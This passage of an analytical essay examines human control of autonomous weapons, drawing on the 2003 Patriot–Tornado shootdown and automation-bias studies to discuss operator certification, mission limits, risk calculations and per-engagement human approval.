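The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. On 22 March the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not answer because its equipment had a fault its crew did not know about. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

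Although the inquiry called the Patriot crew "fully trained", their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, not on the threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms. It had also taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. An inspector who checked only whether they had completed the course would have missed these problems.

In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), John Hawley of the US Army Research Laboratory reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but this information never reached operator training or tactics. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged its users to believe that it would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The Army's own inquiry criticised the training for relying on "rote drills". Hawley warns against blaming the operators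 too much, who in one sense did what the Army had taught them.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the largely automatic way of operating Patriot suited heavy missile attacks but not the war in which it was used. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. The two wrongful shootdowns amounted to about one in 20,000 flights, but 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units. A crew deciding whether to fire needs to know roughly what share of engagements are wrongful, and a course that taught only the system's general reliability would not have taught them that.

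Better training might not have saved the Tornado. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including overly broad criteria for classifying missiles, poor airspace planning and a fault in the Tornado itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. The crew had about a minute to act according to the inquiry, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley. A crew that knew about the misclassification problem and had a minute would have had good reason to wait or ask a neighbouring unit, but in ten seconds they could have used that knowledge only if they had practised for exactly this kind of false alarm.

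### Does knowing more about AI protect people?

The Patriot crews showed automation bias. Training also has to deal with the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, which is the rejection of automated advice that deserves trust. Kahn and colleagues cite the example of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under stress.

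In an early large experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from pictures whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After each answer, most participants received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their minds. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed about 20 per cent of their answers after AI advice. Those with somewhat more background changed 25 per cent, and those with the most changed 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

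If that is right, a short introductory course could be worse than none. But the experiment only compared people who already differed and did not train anyone. Changing an answer was also not always a mistake, since some of the advice was correct. Only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so there is little evidence about people who know the subject well.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were at most 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When only trials with wrong advice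 are counted, the adjusted estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot isolate the effect of West Point's training. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in the practice rounds against the civilians' 52 per cent, and they took part three years later. The gap remained after adjustment for practice scores and AI background, so neither explains it, but something else about the cadets might. The cadets were no better at accepting good advice. They rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, almost the same as the civilians' 45.1 per cent, though some may have been confident in their first answer.

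Cadets changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, but only 4.6 per cent when told that it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and armies should want their officers to respond this way. However, the experiment assigned correct and incorrect advice at random, so the description of the testing was no guide to whether the advice was right. Officers who believe such descriptions, as the cadets did, will trust a system too much if their army exaggerates its test results.

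*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Israeli researchers and a colleague at Georgia Tech, used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, gives the main results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the machine, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

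These results are evidence against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a computer recommends. They do not show that soldiers trust computers the right amount, because a person can trust a machine less than a colleague and still trust it too much. The extra information may help people judge recommendations, or it may only make them more persuasive. To find out, one would need to know whether people who received it approved more of the sound strikes and fewer of the mistaken ones.

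### Whether training reduces automation bias

Some of the most direct evidence on whether training prevents automation bias comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which all participants had completed 20 hours of AI training. According to AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, 44 physicians worked through six cases. Half could consult ChatGPT suggestions that contained deliberate errors in three of the cases, and the other half saw suggestions without errors. The newsletter reports that the training did not prevent automation bias. That conclusion seems fair, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped.

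In a second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave six cases to 72 physicians trained in AI. Three of the AI's recommendations again contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. This group scored significantly higher. A warning about the specific case may therefore help in ways that a course taken months earlier does not. For a weapon, it would be difficult to find a second source of advice that does not make the same mistakes as the first.

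Experience also helps, but not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. When later ones were wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Patriot's users had also built trust from early successes.

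Experiments like these have a big advantage over combat records because the researchers know the right answer, so they can count errors and change one condition at a time. In war, nobody may ever learn whether a destroyed truck was military. But an online survey cannot reproduce fear, a superior demanding a decision, or the consequences of being wrong. The error rates are also artificial. A doctor who meets errors in half the cases has reason to stay alert, whereas a crew whose weapon has worked correctly 2,000 times may have stopped looking for errors. The West Point experiment also left out errors of omission, in which people miss a danger because the machine gave no warning.

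The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a captain will err in battle. They are more useful for deciding what students should practise in a course and what an exam should include.

### From attendance to a certificate

In 2005 and 2006, a Patriot unit trained for the operational test of PDB-6, a major software update. Hawley's team watched the unit complete its training events while individuals and crews failed to reach their performance objectives, so even accurate attendance records could have given the wrong impression of their skills. During the test, friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent".

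A certificate should therefore record how a person performed in an exam on a named weapon and software version. Examiners can build scenarios from the weapon's trials, including trials in which it failed, and ask officers to predict its behaviour before showing them what happened. Self-assessment is a poor substitute because, as Hawley remarks of questionnaires, operators new to a system's functions often "don't know what they don't know".

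The mix of scenarios matters as much as the pass mark. If the weapon fails in two of twenty scenarios, an officer who always trusts it scores 90 per cent, and one who always distrusts it would do just as well if most scenarios were failures. A better exam would include ten scenarios in which the weapon works and ten in which it fails, and require at least nine correct answers in each group. An officer who judges 95 per cent of scenarios correctly would then pass about 84 per cent of the time, and one who judges 70 per cent correctly would pass about 2 per cent of the time (assuming that the answers are independent). Good officers who fail can take a new version, but weak officers would eventually pass if attempts were unlimited. Some errors, such as being unable to switch the weapon off, should mean failure whatever the total score.

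The exam should also test officers when they are tired and when checking the evidence takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct mistaken AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tired participants who searched for undersea threats became more confident in their false alarms. Passing the exam when rested, with all the evidence on one screen, is therefore weak evidence of how an officer will perform during a night in a command post.

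An army can set the certificate's expiry date by retesting some officers after three, six and twelve months to see when their scores drop below the pass mark. The certificate should also lapse early if engineers discover a new fault, or if the unit moves to a different theatre, since the Tornado inquiry criticised training that ignored local threats.

An outsider judging compliance should ask to see the scenarios, the correct answers, each person's answers, and the software version. The examiners should not report to the unit's commander, who needs people to pass. The outsider should also check the failure rate, because an exam that nobody fails is probably too easy.

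### Practising with UNIDIR's scenarios

*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) is a large collection of exercises that instructors could use. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published it and announced it as a "field manual" (UNIDIR, 2026). One of its stated purposes is to train legal advisers and senior decision-makers.

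One volume covers an imaginary war between two states, Alpha and Beta, with 29 scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. Another covers a conflict between Alpha and an armed group. Each scenario describes a military situation and a mission, lists ways an autonomous weapon might be used, and includes questions about IHL. All the scenarios include the question of what the commander needs to know before deciding to deploy the weapon.

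A class might choose the scenario about securing a road where it is unclear who is a civilian. Participants add their own army's weapon, procedures and rules, select one way of using the weapon, and discuss whether and how they could lawfully use it that way. The instructor then changes the conditions, perhaps by making the intelligence less reliable, bringing more civilians into the area or degrading communications. The class must reconsider its conclusions and record what changed.

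The compendium deliberately provides no legal answers and describes no particular weapon. States with different laws and secret equipment can therefore use the same scenarios, but the exercises cannot by themselves test whether anyone understands a weapon. An instructor who wants an exam has to add the weapon's test results, including its known failures, and a marking scheme. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask whoever runs a discussion to stay neutral and not steer participants towards conclusions. This is sensible where governments disagree about the law, but it would be a mistake on a factual question, such as whether a munition confuses ambulances with army trucks, because the trials provide an answer and the officer needs to know it.

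### Weapons that their makers cannot explain

Critics can fairly ask what a course could teach a commander about software that its engineers cannot explain. The usual reply is that, as with artillery, users need to know from testing how the weapon behaves, but not how it works internally. Anaesthetists still do not fully understand how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness, but they know the doses, the side effects and which patients are at risk.

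The Patriot case supports this reply. The Army's own tests had revealed the misclassification problem, so it did not need a deeper theory of the software to warn its crews. It failed to pass this information on to the people who needed it.

But the comparison with medicine is too reassuring. Anaesthetists can draw on the records of millions of patients, and those patients aren't trying to make the drug fail. An enemy will look for situations that the testers missed. Commanders and operators can't rely on test results to predict what the weapon will do in those situations, so only some understanding of how it works will help them.

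An army can test how well officers understand a particular weapon by having them predict the results of trials, including some with unfamiliar surroundings and enemy tricks. If the officers predict well only in familiar conditions, the commander should use the weapon only in those conditions. If they predict poorly even there, more teaching is unlikely to help and the weapon itself is the problem. Repeated failure by well-taught officers would be strong evidence that the weapon falls under the ICRC's proposed ban.

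So the reply is right for a weapon that stays within well-tested limits. But an army that accepts it must also teach officers to treat untested conditions as a reason not to launch, which will sometimes mean giving up a military advantage.

### Retraining after an update

The U.S. Army responded to the 2003 shootdowns by changing Patriot's hardware, software and tactics. The PDB-6 software update was meant to correct many of the faults that the war had exposed. But Hawley reports that an Army assessment found the update demanded more of operators than the existing training standard prepared them for.

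An update can improve a weapon and still make its operators' training out of date. Suppose version 4.2 of the coastal munition sometimes attacks harbour radars, and its operators have learned to keep it away from ports. Version 4.3 corrects this and halves the number of errors overall, but it occasionally attacks the radars of ferries in open water. Operators trained on the old version will keep watching for errors near ports and be less careful at sea, so they may be more likely to miss the new error than newcomers without those habits.

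Patriot also changed gradually. Hawley describes how, over 25 years, added automation turned its crews from manual operators into supervisors of a largely automatic system, while training and assessment stayed much the same. An army that judges each update separately could decide every time that the change is too small to require retraining, so it should also compare the current version with the one on which its people last qualified.

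When pilots move between variants of the same aircraft, airlines teach them the differences instead of repeating the whole course. Armies could do the same when a weapon is updated. If tests show that the update hasn't changed the weapon's behaviour, a notice may be enough. If it changes what the weapon attacks, how it fails or what the operator sees, everyone affected should pass new test scenarios covering those changes before using the weapon.

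Frequent software updates make it hard to keep crews qualified. In 2006 the Army's test command saw no sign that units could spare the time, money or people to train properly on the Army's digital command systems. A force that updates a munition every month would have to retrain crews constantly or let their certificates become meaningless. It could instead release most updates in batches and keep the older version in service until enough people have qualified on the new one. Urgent safety fixes should not wait for the next batch, but the commander can restrict the weapon to simpler missions until crews have qualified on the fix. Before each mission, someone should check that the version loaded on the weapon matches the one on the crew's certificates. This takes a minute and requires no knowledge of the software.

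## Setting the limits of a mission and deciding to attack

Even with a qualified crew and the right software, a commander still has to decide what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and how often. Just Security argues that setting such limits can give people more control than an operator's last-minute intervention. Each limit rules out some possible strikes, so the commander has fewer to assess, but most limits also reduce the chance of hitting the enemy.

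In a hypothetical mission, three enemy tanks will drive along a 20-kilometre stretch of road sometime between noon and four o'clock. A battalion commander can send a drone with eight missiles that finds and attacks tanks without further approval. Farmers and delivery drivers also use the road.

### Targets, area, time and number

The type of target determines which mistakes the drone is likely to make. If it attacks only tanks, the commander mainly has to worry that it will mistake tracked excavators and other heavy machinery for them. If the commander adds supply trucks, any delivery lorry on the road is also at risk. But excluding trucks spares the fuel they carry, which may matter more to the battle than three tanks.

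A narrow target profile is not enough by itself. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) points out that an object's legal protection can change quickly while its technical characteristics stay the same. For example, a house may regain its protection when the soldiers inside leave, even though it looks the same.

With a smaller area, staff can study the ground in detail and mark places such as clinics that the drone must not strike, but the tanks may take a road outside it. A shorter search leaves less time for the situation to change, but the drone may miss the tanks and need a second flight, which exposes the launch crew again. If traffic is evenly spread, halving both the area and the search time reduces the number of civilian vehicles the drone meets to about a quarter.

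A cap on the number of strikes does little to prevent the first mistake, because the drone's first strike may be the wrong one. It is more useful when the drone is likely to repeat a mistake. If the sensor mistakes one excavator in a convoy of six for a tank, it will probably mistake the other five too, and a cap of three strikes would halve the damage. But misses and mistakes also count towards the cap, so a real tank may escape. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions contains a similar limit. It exempts a weapon from its ban only if, among other things, the weapon has fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each designed to detect and engage a single object.

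### Keeping civilians away

Besides estimating the number of civilians in the area, commanders can sometimes reduce it. They can attack during a curfew, block the road, or warn people to stay away. At sea and in the air, forces declare exclusion zones. These measures make it more likely that whatever the weapon encounters is military. But a warning also alerts the enemy, and roadblocks need soldiers, who can rarely set them up behind enemy lines.

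Experience with landmines is a reason not to rely on such measures alone. Boulanin and colleagues write that the fences and warning signs armies used to protect civilians from mines proved ineffective.

### Stopping the weapon and losing contact

If an operator can recall the drone, the commander does not have to foresee everything before launch. Recalling it requires a communications link, an operator who can see what is happening, and enough time to act. The delay between an operator's command and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes, so a recall button may be useless once a missile is on its way.

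Supervision also needs people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, under which a team needs one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. One drone with one payload would need three people, and twenty such drones would need 41. An army that bought drones to save personnel may not have that many people available.

The commander must also decide whether the drone will return, destroy itself or continue if it loses contact. If it always returns, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer, but if it continues, nobody can call it off if they learn that refugees have reached the road. As a compromise, the commander can let it search for a few more minutes before it returns, but only in the part of the area that staff have checked most carefully.

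States addressed this problem for sea mines in the Hague Convention of 1907, which prohibited unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of the user losing control of them. *Meaningful human command* (2023) is more permissive about separation, arguing that a device can remain under command if an adequate connection with a human operator can be shown. That may establish who is in command, but it does not help the refugees, because a commander who is clearly responsible for a drone may still be unable to stop it.

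### When to assess the attack again

According to the ICRC, those responsible for an attack must keep collecting and analysing information until launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack itself. A practical way to do this is to write down in advance which events would make the assessment out of date. For the road, these could be:

- a launch delay of more than 30 minutes
- clearly more civilian traffic than expected
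- weather that the trials did not cover
- loss of the link
- a request to extend the area, the time or the number of strikes

If one of these happens before launch, the commander decides again. If it happens during the flight, the operator pauses the search, or the drone follows its instructions for lost contact. A pause may let the tanks escape, but without such a list, a tired staff might let the drone continue because it is already in the air.

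### The mission in numbers

Assume that the drone wrongly attacks 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles it meets, that it meets each vehicle once, and that its mistakes are independent. Ten civilian vehicles an hour use the road, so a four-hour search of the whole stretch meets 40. The chance of at least one wrongful strike is one minus the chance that the drone spares all 40:

1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33, or 33 per cent

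Now the commander cuts the search to one hour and leaves out the stretch near a village, where most of the traffic is. The drone meets only four civilian vehicles:

1 − 0.99^4 ≈ 0.04, or 4 per cent

If the tanks are equally likely to come at any time in the four hours, a one-hour search has only a 25 per cent chance of finding them. The commander could send the drone out again every hour, but in four full searches it would encounter 16 civilian vehicles, and the total risk would rise to 15 per cent, even though each order alone carries a risk of 4 per cent. Better information would help more. If a scout sees the tanks leave their depot, the commander can choose the right hour and keep the risk at 4 per cent with little loss of military effect.

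| Figure | Where the commander gets it | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of civilian vehicles wrongly attacked | Trials | Vehicles, weather or enemy tricks that the trials did not include |
| 40 or 4 civilian vehicles met | Intelligence, such as a recent traffic count from the air | A closed bridge, a market day, people fleeing |
| 25% chance of the tanks coming in a given hour | Intelligence | A change in the enemy's plans |
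| Number of people harmed by a wrongful strike | Trials for the missile's effects, intelligence for who is likely to be nearby | A full bus instead of a car |

### Why the law sets no threshold

Neither percentage determines whether the attack is lawful. Boulanin and colleagues explain that the relationship between civilian harm and military advantage cannot be quantified. Stopping three tanks that are about to break through a defensive line may justify a risk to civilians that would be excessive if the tanks were on their way to a repair shop.

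A threshold would also weaken the duty to take precautions. If the law allowed any risk below 5 per cent, a commander facing a 4 per cent risk would have no legal reason to wait ten minutes for a school bus to leave the road. Under the existing rule, the commander should wait if that is feasible.

The ICRC would probably reject the four-hour plan without weighing the military advantage. In its view, activating a weapon against a type of military vehicle is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area "could reasonably be expected" to trigger strikes. A one in three chance seems to fit that description, while a 4 per cent chance is debatable. This approach is stricter than treating an occasional misidentification like a stray shell, as a risk to minimise and weigh. It is easier to defend because the drone's mistakes, unlike most stray shells, do not fall near a chosen point. The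 ICRC's proposed treaty would rule out both plans, because it would allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

The calculation is therefore most useful for comparing plans. A commander can use it to see which limit reduces the risk most, and an investigator has something definite to check.

### How the one-hour plan can fail

**The traffic estimate is out of date.** The staff counted four vehicles an hour yesterday, but an overnight bridge closure diverted traffic onto the road. The drone now meets 40 vehicles in its hour, and the risk is back at 33 per cent although nobody has changed the orders. If a new count was feasible, or if someone at headquarters knew about the bridge and had time to report it, the attacker probably failed to take a feasible precaution. An investigator can start by comparing the time of the count with the time of the launch.

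Ten minutes into the flight, the enemy jams the drone's communications, and then a column of refugees turns onto the road. Another aircraft sees them, but nobody can recall the drone, which has orders to continue for the remaining 50 minutes. A review should examine the decision to give it those orders. If the commander had reason to expect jamming and could have set a shorter time limit, being unable to recall the drone when the refugees appeared is no excuse.

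**The weapon is outside its tested conditions.** The trials took place on dry roads, and now it is snowing. If snow raises the error rate to 10 per cent, the chance of at least one wrongful strike among four vehicles is 34 per cent, which would cancel the benefit of the tighter limits. Even without knowing the error rate in snow, the commander can know that nobody has tested the drone in those conditions and that the 1 per cent figure no longer applies.

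### How much one decision can cover

The rules on targeting apply to each "attack", but lawyers disagree about how much activity counts as one attack. *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024), by Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, describes two extremes. If every shot is a separate attack and a commander must judge each one, autonomous weapons are unlawful. If everything after one activation is a single attack, a commander can authorise a great deal of autonomous activity with one decision.

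An example from the Asser Institute (2024) shows how much the counts can differ. At noon, a commander activates a weapon against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At three o'clock, the same weapon fires six shots at four tanks guarding a city's main routes. Counting shots gives 13 attacks, and counting targets gives eight. Kwik's method, which groups strikes that are close together in time and space, gives five. The institute doesn't explain this figure, but presumably the platoon counts as one attack and the four tanks on separate routes count as four.

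Whether a flight counts as one attack or several affects proportionality. In the road mission, one of the three tanks might stop beside a crowded bus stop. A strike on that tank, considered alone, might cause excessive harm. If the whole flight is one attack, the commander could try to justify that harm by the advantage of destroying all three tanks. The longer the flight and the more targets it includes, the easier this justification becomes.

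The ICRC holds that each engagement is a separate attack that starts when the weapon is activated, which largely rules out this reasoning. One decision may cover several attacks, but every possible strike must be lawful. The ICRC accepts that strikes can share a military advantage if they are part of a concerted operation with defined limits, such as when a group of munitions destroys several radars to disable an air-defence system.

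Boulanin and colleagues prefer to say that an attack starts when the weapon is activated, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger. Another view is that it starts only when the weapon detects or selects a target. The first view better suits the commander's duties, because an attack that began only at detection could start and finish without any person making a decision during it.

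The campaign group Article 36 (2015) accepts that one attack can include several uses of force, but says the attack must be bounded in time and space. It should be small enough for a commander to get and assess the information needed for an informed judgement. Kwik also takes a middle position, and his method is meant to help commanders work out how often they must re-verify targets or consider cancelling the attack.

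Closeness in time and space is a good starting point, but how quickly the facts can change matters at least as much. One decision might reasonably cover six hours over an empty stretch of sea but only a few minutes over a road out of a besieged town. A commander should be able to say how long the information about civilians will remain reliable, and the weapon should not search for longer than that without a new decision. As the four one-hour flights show, dividing a long search into short ones reduces the danger only if someone checks the road again before each flight.

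### Only objects that are military by nature

The ICRC wants a treaty to take some of these choices away from commanders by allowing autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Earlier Geneva drafts, including the one from December 2025, contained this restriction. The July 2026 draft did not, and the ICRC asked the negotiators to put it back.

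Other objects become military objectives because of their location, use or purpose. Examples are a hill, a hotel that houses troops, and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. Their status is much less stable than a tank's because it can depend on what the enemy is doing or intends to do, which a sensor cannot reliably detect from shape or heat.

One objection is that the restriction would protect lawful targets, because an enemy could move ammunition in ordinary lorries, knowing that no autonomous weapon may attack them. But a person could still select a lorry and fire a guided missile at it. The restriction would hinder the attacker most where jamming prevents an operator from doing this, but jamming would also prevent anyone from correcting an autonomous weapon's mistake about a lorry.

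Another objection is that the restriction would not prevent every wrongful strike. Some armies build armoured ambulances on the same hull as their troop carriers, and a profile based on shape could match both. The ICRC claims only that the restriction lowers the risk, which is clearly right. The commander would still have to check for ambulances and for civilians near a tank.

### A ban on targeting people

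The ICRC would also prohibit autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The July draft contained no such ban. Soldiers may not attack enemies who are surrendering or defenceless because of wounds, and a person's status can change within seconds. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one preparing to fire it. Even people disagree about some signals, such as a white flag. The ICRC lists Belgium and France among the states that regard it as a sign of surrender, and Canada and the United States among those that regard it as a request to talk.

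*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) answers critics who argue that autonomous weapons cannot reliably tell lawful targets from protected ones. It says they misunderstand the principle of distinction and overlook how armed forces develop and use these weapons. The reply is reasonable when civilians are the only concern, because a commander can choose a place without any. It works less well for soldiers who surrender or are wounded, because they may be present wherever there are enemy soldiers.

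Some experts also expect that machines will one day overcome these difficulties. If machines recognised surrender better than frightened soldiers do, a permanent ban could lead to more deaths. The ICRC answers that the most successful bans were adopted before armies used the weapons, as with blinding lasers. It also worries that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire weapons that target people. These arguments support a ban even if some uses would be lawful, which matters because the ICRC's legal argument shows a serious risk of violations but not that every use would be unlawful.

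The ban can also look arbitrary, since a weapon that attacks a tank kills the crew inside. States drew the same distinction for mines in 1997, banning those designed to be triggered by a person but not those designed to be triggered by a vehicle. The distinction makes sense if the concern is how reliably a weapon can identify a lawful target, but less so to those who object to machines killing people at all.

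Under the ICRC's proposed ban, armies could no longer let guns defend a base against attackers on foot without a person deciding whether to fire. In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues found that existing sentry guns passed control to a person for that decision. Armies could keep using guns in this way, but they might have to remove any automatic mode for firing at people, because the proposed wording covers a weapon's design as well as its use.

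## Approving each engagement: what it adds and where it fails

Mission limits depend on forecasts of traffic, weather and sensor errors. If a person has to approve each strike, someone looks at the actual vehicle before the missile is launched and may be able to stop a strike based on a bad forecast. How much protection this gives depends on what that person can see, how long they have, and whether they can refuse in practice.

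### What a working rule would require

The rule "a person must approve each engagement" is too short to work, because an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on would satisfy it. A fuller version would forbid a weapon to strike until a person who is free to refuse has examined that target using current information and authorised that strike.

*What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini's report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, recommends that designers give operators the information behind the machine's proposal, and the reasons for it, in a form people can understand. It also recommends sensors that extend the operator's own senses, as well as those that report an algorithm's inferences. An operator who sees only a red box labelled "tank" has little basis for disagreeing, but a video of the same object might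 show an excavator's digging arm. The operator also needs to see what is near the target and how old the picture is.

The approver has from the moment the weapon's report arrives until the last moment a reply can be sent in time. Suppose a drone reports a vehicle that will disappear into a wood in 90 seconds, and the picture and the reply each take five seconds to transmit. The approver then has 80 seconds. An army can test whether that is enough by giving trained operators recorded cases under different time limits and seeing at which limit their errors start to rise.

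The power to refuse depends mostly on what happens when the supervisor doesn't respond. If the supervisor only has a veto, the strike goes ahead without a response, so a supervisor who is distracted or cut off permits every strike. Under an approval rule, a lack of response has to count as a refusal. Refusing must also be safe for the person who does it, because officers who have to justify every refusal to a superior, but never an approval, will soon learn to approve.

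### The case for asking every time

In the mission against three tanks on a road, a bridge closure could send ten times the expected traffic past the drone, or refugees could arrive after launch. An approver with a good picture and a working link would see either change. This is the clearest advantage of approving each engagement over a judgement made before launch, which can draw only on the information available then.

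People and machines also make different mistakes. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that machine-learning systems are prone to strange errors that a human operator would easily detect. For instance, researchers altered a photograph of a school bus so slightly that people saw no change, but an image classifier took it for an ostrich. No manual can list all such errors for a commander in advance, but a person approving each attack doesn't need a list to catch an error like this one, because they would still see a bus on the screen.

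A rule that a person must approve each engagement is simple to state, and it lets investigators identify someone who made the decision. It is also hard to weaken quietly, because a government that stopped requiring approvals would have to change what its crews do. It could interpret a phrase like "appropriate levels of human judgment" more loosely without changing the wording.

Another argument for approving each attack is that it respects the people targeted. Amoroso and Tamburrini hold that if a machine decides whom to attack, its targets lose any chance of appealing to the shared humanity of the people on the other side. This is persuasive when a soldier is trying to surrender. It is less persuasive as a general rule of war, because artillery crews rarely see the people they kill, and few lawyers think this makes shelling an enemy trench less dignified than other killing. For the argument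 to hold, the approver must also consider the target with care, because glancing at a blurred shape for a few seconds shows the person little more respect than leaving the decision to the software.

Armed forces sometimes want approval for their own reasons. An early version of Brimstone, a British missile, searched for targets by itself after launch, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a laser-guided version so that a person could select the target. Approval was relatively easy there because the Taliban had no serious means of jamming aircraft or shooting down fast jets, but it is harder against a stronger enemy.

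### Speed, jamming and numbers

A missile that flies at 900 metres a second and appears on a ship's radar 27 kilometres away arrives in 30 seconds. If eight arrive together, an approver has less than four seconds for each, even if the guns need no time. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that some defences may be too fast for people to follow and suggest a special regime for them, in which the display could, for example, use colours to show how closely each incoming object resembles a known projectile. Exempting missile defence from the approval rule seems right, but as the Patriot shootdowns showed, the crew must then know what else the system might mistake for a missile.

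Jamming is a harder problem because it affects attack as well as defence. A drone that cannot reach its operator cannot get approval, so under a strict rule it must not strike, and the enemy can protect a tank column with a jammer. Some drones avoid this by trailing a fibre-optic cable, but the cable limits their range. An army that accepted the rule in peacetime would be under heavy pressure to drop it early in a war it was losing. It might therefore keep an autonomous mode in the software for emergencies, and its crews would then rely on the mode they had practised least when they were under the most strain.

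Large numbers of weapons weaken the rule more gradually. Suppose 20 drones each propose a target every ten minutes, which makes two proposals a minute, and a proper review takes one minute. The army needs two people reviewing constantly. With one person, each target gets 30 seconds. With 100 drones and one person, each gets six. The army can add approvers, let targets escape, or shorten the reviews. Shortening them is easiest, and a rule that requires approval but sets no standard for it allows this.

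### Approval in Gaza and Iran

The best-known account of hurried approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000. They said an officer might spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the person was male. According to the investigation, this went on even though the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

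The Israeli army denied this, saying that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently.

The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot compare either account with the army's logs. The two accounts may also conflict less than they appear to, because an army can require independent examination in writing while its officers spend 20 seconds on it. Such a gap is plausible given the workload. One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts, but at an hour each would need more than 18 years of full-time work.

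The American military confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the 2026 conflict with Iran and said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. That assurance is useful, but it would be true whether an analyst spent an hour or 20 seconds on each target. To judge the approvals, one would need to know how long people had to decide, what they saw besides the machine's output, and how often they refused.

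This is only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons, because the tools, as described, recommended targets and people authorised the strikes. If the officers' account of Lavender is accurate, a force can satisfy a bare approval rule and still make much the same mistakes that people fear from autonomous weapons. Approval could still prevent some errors, since even a 20-second check would have removed the women whom the software had marked by mistake. An autonomous weapon with the same target list would not have had that check. The experiment with Israeli military personnel described earlier found no automation bias, so the officers' account does not show that approvers always give way to machines.

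### The road mission with an approver

The road mission makes it possible to compare approval with tighter limits. In the four-hour search of the whole road, the drone meets 40 civilian vehicles and would wrongly attack 1 per cent of them, which gives a 33 per cent chance of at least one wrongful strike. Now suppose that an approver sees every target the drone proposes and stops 70 per cent of the wrongful strikes. The rate per vehicle falls to 0.3 per cent:

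1 − 0.997^40 ≈ 0.11, or 11 per cent

If the approver stops only 10 per cent of them, the rate is 0.9 per cent and approval achieves very little:

1 − 0.991^40 ≈ 0.30, or 30 per cent

The same sums for the narrower searches, which avoid the busy stretch near the village, give the following risks.

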